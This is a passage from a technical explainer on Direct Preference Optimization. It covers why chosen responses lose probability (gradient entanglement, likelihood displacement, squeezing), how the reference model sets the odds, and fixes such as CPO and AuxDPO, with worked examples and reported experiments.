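Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the general condition for a fall and call the effect gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by

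$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. The dot product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large when the parameter changes that raise one response also raise the other. In that case, lowering the rejected response drags the chosen one down with it. Three sets of invented values, with $C=1$, give three different outcomes.

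| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap widens in all three cases, so the loss improves. The chosen response loses probability only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues often observed longer rejected gradients in practice. They also prove, for simplified models, that the dot product of the two gradients grows as the responses share more tokens.

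The case in the last row also occurs in practice. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses in Llama-3 8B but raised both in Mistral 7B. A rise in both could be the worse outcome in safety training, since the rejected response may be what the developers want the model to stop writing.

### Why preferring "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

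The entanglement condition applies to any network, but it doesn't explain which pairs have similar gradients or which other responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues answer part of this by analysing the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $W_z$, and the token's logit is the dot product $W_z\cdot h$. To keep the mathematics tractable, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly.

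Take a pair in which each response is a single token. A DPO step changes the unembeddings of the two tokens, and this part behaves like the independent logits above: it can only help the chosen token. The step also moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, which changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$$

A token loses probability when its logit rises by less than the average change across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, so the chosen token's logit may hardly move. A third token's unembedding may align closely with the difference, and its logit can then rise more than the chosen token's.

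An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can happen. The first coordinate represents how affirmative a word is, and the second how moderate it is. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, 1), which points towards more affirmative and more moderate words. The table shows the result of moving $h$ by 1.5 times that vector while keeping the unembeddings fixed.

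| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

"No" has become far more likely relative to "Never", as the label required, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the model had to answer in one token. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt and preference pair. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and discarded any run in which the loss rose. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs.

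| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
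| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which tokenisers treat as separate tokens. Catastrophic displacement occurred when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, as the theory predicts.

These figures are drops between any two steps of a run, so they are weak evidence of where the run ended. In OLMo-1B, after five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens with the largest gains. In Llama-3-8B, "Sure" recovered from its drop and finished 0.86 above its starting probability. The catastrophic phase was therefore temporary in both cases, but stopping the OLMo run at step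 five would have left a model that agreed with statements it was meant to reject.

The experiment shows that several possible causes of the fall aren't necessary. It used one prompt and one token per response, so the fall can't depend on conflicts between training examples or on response length. Limited capacity can't explain it either, since an 8-billion-parameter model can easily fit a single pair. DPO's unlimited margin isn't necessary, because IPO, which has a finite target, lowered the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B.

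### What changes when responses have many tokens

Responses in a real dataset often begin with the same words. While they do, the network computes one next-token distribution, $p$, for both. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is $e-p$, where $e$ is a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 for all others. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, so at the first position where they differ the update is

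$$(e_w-p)-(e_l-p)=e_w-e_l$$

The softmax terms cancel, so the gradient directly affects only the logits of the two competing tokens, raising the preferred token's and lowering the other's. Earlier positions, where both responses have the same token, contribute nothing to the gradient.

After that position, the two responses have different contexts. Suppose the chosen response is "Paris is the capital" and the rejected one is "Lyon is the capital". The second token is "is" in both, but the network predicts it from distribution $p$ after "Paris" and $q$ after "Lyon". The updates, $e-p$ in the first context and $-(e-q)$ in the second, no longer cancel. Training raises the probability of "is" after "Paris" and lowers it after "Lyon". The network probably has similar hidden embeddings in the two contexts, so lowering the probability after "Lyon" also lowers it after "Paris". This can weaken or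 reverse the increase for words in the chosen response that had nothing to do with the preference.

For the last layer, Razin and colleagues turn this into a formula. The entangling dot product becomes a sum over every position $k$ in the chosen response and every position $k'$ in the rejected one:

$$\sum_k\sum_{k'}\alpha_{k,k'}\;h_k\cdot h'_{k'},\qquad \alpha_{k,k'}=(e_{w,k}-p_k)\cdot(e_{l,k'}-q_{k'})$$

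Here $h_k$ and $h'_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings at those positions. The coefficient $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2 and is positive when the model makes similar errors at the two positions. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets, so similar hidden embeddings usually lower the probability of the chosen response. A corresponding sum over pairs of positions within the chosen response usually raises it. The probability falls most when the first sum is large compared with the second. Razin and colleagues base their CHES score, which they use to filter preference pairs, on this comparison.

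The number of terms also matters. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, more than 99% of the dot products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. A long rejected response therefore tends to add many terms that lower the preferred response's probability.

Other pairs in the dataset can lower a preferred response's probability further. Razin and colleagues show that, for single-token responses, training on one prompt's pair also raises the probability of that pair's chosen token on other prompts with similar hidden embeddings. This creates a conflict when one prompt's chosen token is another's rejected token. Even when two pairs share no tokens, training on one can lower the probability of the other's chosen token, because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one.

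### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues also tested for displacement in safety training. They tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was preferred. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

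After one pass of DPO, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusals on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. This took only about a dozen updates, since the training set had about 370 pairs in batches of 32. Nothing in the data rewarded the models for being helpful at the expense of safety in general.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" over "Never" because the features that make both responses refusals largely cancel, so the update follows incidental differences between them. The chosen refusals became less likely, and harmful answers took their place. Training on the two-refusal pairs alone lowered the refusal rates, as training on the full data had. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers also lowered them, which is less surprising because the chosen responses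 were themselves harmful.

When models were trained on pairs of a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled non-refusal, the chosen responses gained probability and refusal rates did not drop. The comparison is not entirely clean, because these runs used one-fifth the learning rate and the responses came from a range of other models. The failure occurred with pairs that each model had written itself, so on-policy data do not prevent catastrophic displacement.

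### The squeezing effect

The mechanism in Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, starts from the downward push alone. Suppose that an update lowers the log-probability of one token, $l$, in a single softmax. Its logit falls by $\eta(1-p_l)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the logit of every other token $v$ rises by $\eta p_v$. The likeliest alternative therefore gets the largest increase, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also derives for online reinforcement learning. For a small step, the change in each alternative's log-probability is

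$$\Delta\log p_v\approx\eta\Big(p_v+p_l-\sum_u p_u^2\Big)$$

An alternative gains probability only if its current probability exceeds $\sum_u p_u^2-p_l$. This threshold is high when the distribution is concentrated on one token and the rejected token is already rare. The next table shows the effect of the same step, with $\eta=1$, on two invented distributions.

| Token | Rare rejected token: before | After | Common rejected token: before | After |
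|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.441 |
| Likeliest alternative | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.30 | 0.444 |
| Second alternative | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.070 |
| Third alternative | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.046 |

When the rejected token is common, lowering its probability raises the probability of every alternative. When it is rare, lowering its probability frees less than 0.01, yet the most likely token gains almost 0.06 because the other alternatives also lose probability to it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. DPO is prone to it because the weight in its gradient depends on the margin, not on how likely the rejected response is. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half, including pairs whose rejected response the model would almost never write, which are common in off-policy data.

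To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracked several kinds of text, including rewordings of both responses and answers to other questions. All of them became less likely during DPO. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, one at each position of the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during SFT. This shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, although these tokens do not form a text that the model would write, since each one follows the words of the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why heavily trained models sometimes repeat phrases.

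They also included the rejected responses in SFT to make them more probable before DPO began. The other responses then lost probability more slowly, and ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time after four epochs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* did the same with Pythia-410M. The fall in unrelated responses shrank from 27.55 to 20.27, but the chosen responses fell by 12.20, slightly more than without the change to SFT. In that model, squeezing seems to account for some of the damage to unrelated text but not for the fall in the chosen responses.

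Razin and colleagues have a theoretical reason to doubt that squeezing is the whole explanation. Ren and Sutherland proved their result for a linear model with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. In that model, the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the squeeze, and the chosen token's rate of change is proportional to $1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$, as it was for independent logits. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that the correct class loses probability under squeezing, but its lemma covers only the downward push.

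The objection is sound for the first token at which two responses differ, where the softmax terms cancel. It is weaker for later tokens, because training pushes down the rejected response in a context where nothing offsets that push. Squeezing can therefore occur there, and shared parameters can carry the effect into the chosen response's context. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the upward and downward pushes interact over a whole sequence in a more complicated way than in their proof. The two theories are compatible, because similarity between the responses determines how strongly the chosen one is pushed down, while squeezing helps to explain why the model's most probable tokens gain so much.

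### Other explanations of the fall

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into mere suppression of that response, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_l)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_w)}=-\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

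If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to an equal change in the chosen response's. As the rejected response's probability falls toward zero, the loss's sensitivity to it grows without limit, while its sensitivity to the chosen response's probability approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* makes a similar argument from the curvature of the logarithm.

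The ratio is correct but overstates the imbalance, largely because it compares sensitivities to probabilities rather than log-probabilities. Training adjusts logits, and a change in a logit has a tiny effect on the probability of a response that is already rare. The sensitivities to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size, at β times the pair's weight, and both shrink as the margin widens. An imbalance in the actual update has to come from the network's gradients, as gradient entanglement describes.

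In the *3D-Properties* experiment, a small network selected from ten responses to each of four prompts. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely as the unseen responses gained probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* reports the same rise and fall in the chosen response. When *3D-Properties* gave chosen and rejected responses a starting probability of 0.12, to imitate on-policy data, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and the unseen ones gained little. The problem was more severe when the starting probabilities were as low as 0.02. This agrees with the squeezing effect, since a rejected response that starts out common takes longer to become rare.

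*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers very unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient can remain large and noisy. The paper concludes that squeezing comes from failing to regulate this contribution, not from a flaw in preference optimisation itself.

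All of these analyses describe a single update, but a training run consists of thousands. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether the effect of the downward push persists. They took responses from the finished model and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the DPO update moved the model towards those responses. In Pythia-2.8B, on prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement towards the final responses came from the upward push on chosen responses, and the downward push had no clear effect in either direction. On prompts from a different dataset, the downward push moved the model away from the final responses early in training and towards them later, while the upward push did the reverse.

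This is a good reason not to assume that squeezing steadily determines what a DPO model ends up writing. It is weaker evidence about displacement itself, because Wang and colleagues tracked the final model's own responses rather than the chosen ones, and they had tuned their settings for stable training. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) extends the same analysis of negative updates from DPO to online reinforcement learning.

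### Whether a fall is inevitable after supervised fine-tuning

Some researchers have blamed the SFT stage that normally precedes DPO, and there is a mathematical argument for expecting a fall after it. Suppose that SFT worked perfectly, so that the reference model produces responses with exactly the same distribution as the chosen responses in the data. The average change in their log-probability during DPO is then

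$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can only fall or stay the same. When a model already matches a distribution, any change to the model's probabilities makes typical samples from that distribution less likely.

This argument assumes that SFT fits the chosen responses perfectly. It rarely does, and in many projects the chosen responses come from a different source from the SFT data. The formula also describes an average over the whole distribution, so training could still raise the probability of the particular responses in a finite dataset by memorising them. If the reference model generated both responses in each pair, the formula applies to their combined log-probability, which must fall on average. The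 chosen response's log-probability can still rise if the rejected response's falls by more.

Experiments also contradict the general claim. Chosen responses gained probability in Mistral 7B on the Reddit summaries, and in both refusal models when the pairs set refusals against non-refusals. On Pythia-410M, a calibrated variant of the DPO loss raised them by 1.0, whereas standard DPO lowered them by 11.9. When Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token experiment without SFT, the probability of "Yes" still dropped from 0.94 to 0.10 in Llama-3-8B. SFT is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for chosen responses to lose probability. It can make the drop worse, since Ren and Sutherland found a steeper decline after longer SFT, as the squeezing effect would predict for a model with more concentrated predictions.

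### When the fall is harmless

The log-probability of the chosen responses can fall without the model's answers getting worse. Even a fall of 11.9, spread evenly over 100 tokens, makes each token only about 11% less likely. If a question has thousands of good answers, the policy can make the one in the dataset less likely while making good answers more likely overall. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved many models on such tasks.

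How much a fall in probability matters also depends on how good the chosen response was. Yuan and colleagues point out that when both responses come from a model still in training, the better one may be mediocre, so it isn't clear that its probability should rise. A fall is more worrying if the chosen response is close to ideal, for example because an expert or a much stronger model wrote it.

A fall in the preferred response's probability is least likely to be harmless when a task has few acceptable answers. In mathematics, most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong, and Razin and colleagues regard the drops in mathematical and reasoning scores that several groups have seen after DPO as cases of catastrophic displacement. There are many ways to refuse a request, however, so a shift from one refusal to another in the SORRY-Bench runs would have been harmless. The researchers could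 recognise the damage only by generating new responses and counting the refusals.

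## Choosing a reference model and allowing for the model's limits

Hugging Face's trainer uses the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another. The choice matters because the reference determines how strong a preference has to be before the trained model acts on it. The network may also be unable to represent the preferences in the data, however long it trains.

### How the reference model sets the odds

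Applying the formula for the best RLHF policy to both responses in a pair and taking the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The policy's log-odds for a pair are therefore the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.

Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and the chosen response's reward is higher by 0.5, so about 62% of raters prefer it. When β is 0.1, the reward difference adds 5 to the log-odds of the chosen response, which multiplies its odds by about 148. The best policy still favours the rejected response by about 6.7 to 1, because moving further towards the chosen response would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward. The best policy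 would favour the chosen response only if β were below about 0.072.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) write the same result in terms of α, the true share of raters who favour the chosen response. They state that, for both DPO and RLHF, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$.

### Whether a poor reference makes DPO and RLHF diverge

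Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy ranks every pair as the raters do. When it doesn't, as in the example, they say RLHF stops at its compromise while DPO keeps increasing the policy's advantage over the reference. Because the gradient shrinks as that advantage grows, training can stall at a policy that improves on the reference but still ranks the rejected response higher.

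Most of this argument fails when checked against DPO's derivation. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the data cover all the responses and include minority labels in their true proportion, the loss on a pair is lowest when the margin equals the reward difference. Dividing by β then gives DPO the same log-odds as RLHF, which are −1.9 in the example. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the central substitution in DPO's derivation holds whatever the sign of the log-odds, and one of their later equations gives DPO's optimum the RLHF log-odds.

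Their proof that the methods diverge uses one fixed label for each pair, which makes the labels unanimous, and no finite margin is best for unanimous labels. This problem equally affects pairs that meet their condition, and it doesn't depend on how the reference model ranks the responses.

They also write that the gradient is small when the reference strongly favours the rejected response. At the first step, however, every pair has a weight of one half, whatever the reference. Later, the weight depends on how far the log-odds have moved, regardless of whether they have become positive. But the log-odds of a badly ranked pair must move further to become positive, so the pair's weight shrinks more before the ranking changes.

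The weaker claim that a lower loss need not mean a correct ranking still holds. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference's log-odds favour the rejected response by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1. Its last column, derived from the formula for the optimum, gives the share of raters who must prefer the chosen response before even a perfectly trained policy would favour it.

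| Reference's lead for the rejected response, $c$ | As odds | Loss at which the ranking changes | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 0.598 | 55% |
| 6.9 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.406 | 67% |
| 20 | 490 million to 1 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 46.7 | $2\times10^{20}$ to 1 | 0.009 | 99% |

The last row is plausible for long responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7 across pairs.

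They also report that 45.5% of the pairs violated their condition. That figure depends on rewards whose average difference was only 0.02 (0.20 after dividing by β = 0.1). With a difference that small, Bradley-Terry raters would pick the better response 50.5% of the time. Real preferences between a good and a bad answer are surely stronger, so the rewards were probably on a different scale from the one the formula needs. The 45.5% is best read as roughly the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

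### Constrained preference optimisation

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards positive log-odds on the labelled pairs. (Contrastive Preference Optimization, a different loss, has the same abbreviation.) After some approximation, the term becomes a target that the margin has to clear:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\text{margin}-\gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\right)\right]$$

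Setting γ to zero gives ordinary DPO. A large enough γ makes the loss's optimum rank every pair correctly.

Taken literally, the formula can't work with whole responses. For the pair in the first section, with log-probabilities of −40 and −38, the target at γ = 0.25 would exceed $10^{16}$. No margin could come close to that, so the pair's weight would stay at 1 throughout training. The loss would then become the unweighted one that led Rafailov and colleagues' baseline to repeat the word "when". The CPO models wrote answers of normal length, so the code presumably rescales these probabilities. Anyone adopting the loss should check how it does this, because the guarantee depends on the rescaling.

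On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, CPO won 26.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, and DPO 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the figures were 32.6% and 28.9%. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues first made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from a fifth of the data. DPO then scored 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and CPO 27.6%. But the fine-tuning also made the policy's starting point worse, so the test doesn't show how much of DPO's poor score came from the reference.

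A cruder fix treated the reference as neutral whenever it favoured the rejected response. It scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so removing the reference's wrong rankings doesn't fully explain CPO's performance.

### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen and colleagues measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Training dashboards usually show a different metric, such as "rewards/accuracies" in Hugging Face's trainer. That metric is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, even if the policy still gives the rejected one more probability.

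Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, report both measures for Mistral 7B on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback.

| β | Correct by implicit reward | Correct by policy probability | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

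At the common setting of 0.1, a dashboard would show 72% while the policy ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% in a range of published models on the usual preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, the DPO versions of Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B both scored 42%, although the formula for the optimum predicts a median of 99% across the values of β they tried. That prediction is probably too high because it treats unanimous labels as near-certain preferences. Length also lowers the measured accuracy, because every extra token reduces a response's total probability and chosen responses tend to be longer. After dividing by length, the two models scored 54% and 53%, still close to guessing.

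Chen and colleagues tracked how rankings changed as they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for five epochs on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly. Rankings improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B behaved similarly.

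Training until the rankings are right would be a mistake. In the table above, the run with the best rankings produced worse answers than the run at β = 0.01, and Tulu 2 7B ranked 68% of pairs correctly at β = 0.005 while its output was degenerate. Chen and colleagues saw the same conflict within a single run. Ranking accuracy and the win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers) rose together at first. Once the weights had moved far from the reference, the win rate fell while accuracy and test loss kept improving. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

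A wrong ranking matters most when the rejected response is one the model would actually write and must not, such as a common factual error in a short answer. It may mean very little when the responses are two essays of different lengths. Since $c$ depends only on the reference model, a practitioner can calculate it for every pair before training and see which important pairs DPO is unlikely to correct.

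### When the network cannot express the reward

The result that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes a policy flexible enough to set each response's probability separately. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO does when no setting of the parameters produces the true reward.

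Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the network can produce, and let $n_{a,a'}$ be the number of times that the data compare responses $a$ and $a'$. With unlimited labels for those comparisons, DPO chooses

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{a,a'}n_{a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(a\succ a')\,\big\|\,p_r(a\succ a')\big)$$

where $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $p_r$ is the one that reward $r$ predicts. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards within the network's reach. If the true reward belongs to that set, the counts don't matter, because a perfect fit is perfect under any weighting. Otherwise the network has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts decide which pairs win.

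Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^{\theta}, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. The reference has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability one third and the average reward is 2.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, and every label reflects true preferences. The true rewards of these two responses differ by 1, and their implicit rewards differ by βθ. If β is 10, DPO matches the data with θ = 0.1. But raising θ also lowers the probability of the second response, the best one, so the average reward falls to about 1.97.

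The next table extends the example to other mixes of comparisons, all with β = 10.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| First against third only | 0.10 | 0.301 | 1.97 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.04 | 0.348 | 2.01 |
| First against second only | −0.05 | 0.350 | 2.02 |
| Second against third only | −0.20 | 0.402 | 2.07 |
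| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 0.351 | 2.02 |

RLHF with the true reward can't make this mistake, because it scores the policy on everything the policy produces, including the second response. Comparing only the second and third responses gives the highest average reward in the table, but not the best result by the RLHF objective, because it moves the policy so far that the KL penalty of 0.13 outweighs the gain of 0.07.

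Unlike the failures in the previous sections, this one occurs even though the labels are unlimited and correct, the optimiser finds the exact minimum, and every response starts with a probability of one third. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that DPO can be unreliable even when the reference model covers every response.

It is less clear how often the problem occurs in practice. A model with billions of trainable parameters can probably fit every margin in a dataset of 60,000 pairs, in which case the limit won't show up on the training pairs. The limit should matter more when only a few parameters are trainable, as with low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network to save memory.

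### Absorbing the misfit with AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives each response in the dataset a trainable number of its own, δ, and adds it to that response's implicit reward in the loss. The offsets can account for the part of the reward that the network can't express. Without a restriction they could account for all of it, and the network would learn nothing. A penalty therefore pushes the following average towards zero:

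$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\delta_{w}^{(i)}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})+\delta_{l}^{(i)}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})\Big)$$

Close to the reference model, adding offsets that satisfy this condition to the reward wouldn't change the policy that RLHF finds.

In the three-response example, the condition forces the first two offsets to be equal and leaves the third free. With θ = −0.05 and offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, the implicit rewards plus offsets are exactly 2, 3 and 1. AuxDPO can therefore fit all three comparisons at once, and θ ends up very close to its RLHF value, however often each pair occurs. AuxDPO still needs some comparisons that involve the second response. If the data compared only the first and third, the offsets could fit every label whatever the value of θ.

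Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. Training on UltraFeedback's general preferences is unlikely to have taught the model that much chemistry or law. It scored 10.4% in chemistry before training, about the level of guessing, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in a usable form.

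As the theory predicts, AuxDPO outperformed DPO by more when the researchers trained fewer parameters, such as only the last layer or a small adapter. DPO itself improved as they unfroze more of the network.

The theory explains AuxDPO's gains less well for full fine-tuning. If the trainable parameters outnumber the responses and the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly. AuxDPO then applies the condition loosely, one batch at a time, and needs an extra rule to stop the offsets from shrinking to zero. The gains may be real, but they are harder to attribute to correcting the misfit. AuxDPO also has to compute the reference model's gradients for each response, which ordinary DPO does not. For these reasons, AuxDPO makes most sense for adapter training. When memory allows, training more of the network is a simpler first step.

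### Which model to use as the reference

The usual advice is to run SFT on responses like those in the pairs, then use the result as both the starting policy and the reference. DPO then starts from a model that already writes in roughly the style of the data. The original DPO experiments did this with SFT on the preferred responses, and Xu and colleagues found that extra SFT before DPO made a model safer. But SFT doesn't correct the rankings. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the preferred responses alone and saw little change in ranking accuracy, which is unsurprising because that training contains no information about what makes the rejected responses worse. More SFT isn't always better either. Ren and Sutherland found that likelihood fell more steeply after a longer SFT stage.

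The reference model can differ from the starting model. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models against stronger references, trying several values of β each time. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination of model and reference.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
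|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (SFT) | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the starting model. Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, was worse after training with the Mistral reference than before, and it produced degenerate output at every β of 0.1 or less. When the reference differs from the starting policy, the margins are not zero at the first step, so some pairs start with large weights and others with almost no weight, for reasons unrelated to their labels.

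The starting model remains the sensible default reference, since even the best result is only weak support for using a stronger one. In that result, the trained model only matched its reference, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.6 without any DPO. A developer with access to that model could have started from it instead.

Removing the reference model gave worse results in the same experiments. Liu and colleagues replaced the implicit reward with β times the policy's log-probability and changed nothing else. The best version scored 12.8, against 16.3 for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. It ranked 70% of pairs correctly, against 61% for DPO, which is another reason not to choose a model by its ranking accuracy. Losses that succeed without a reference model add some other restraint.

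### Updating the reference during training

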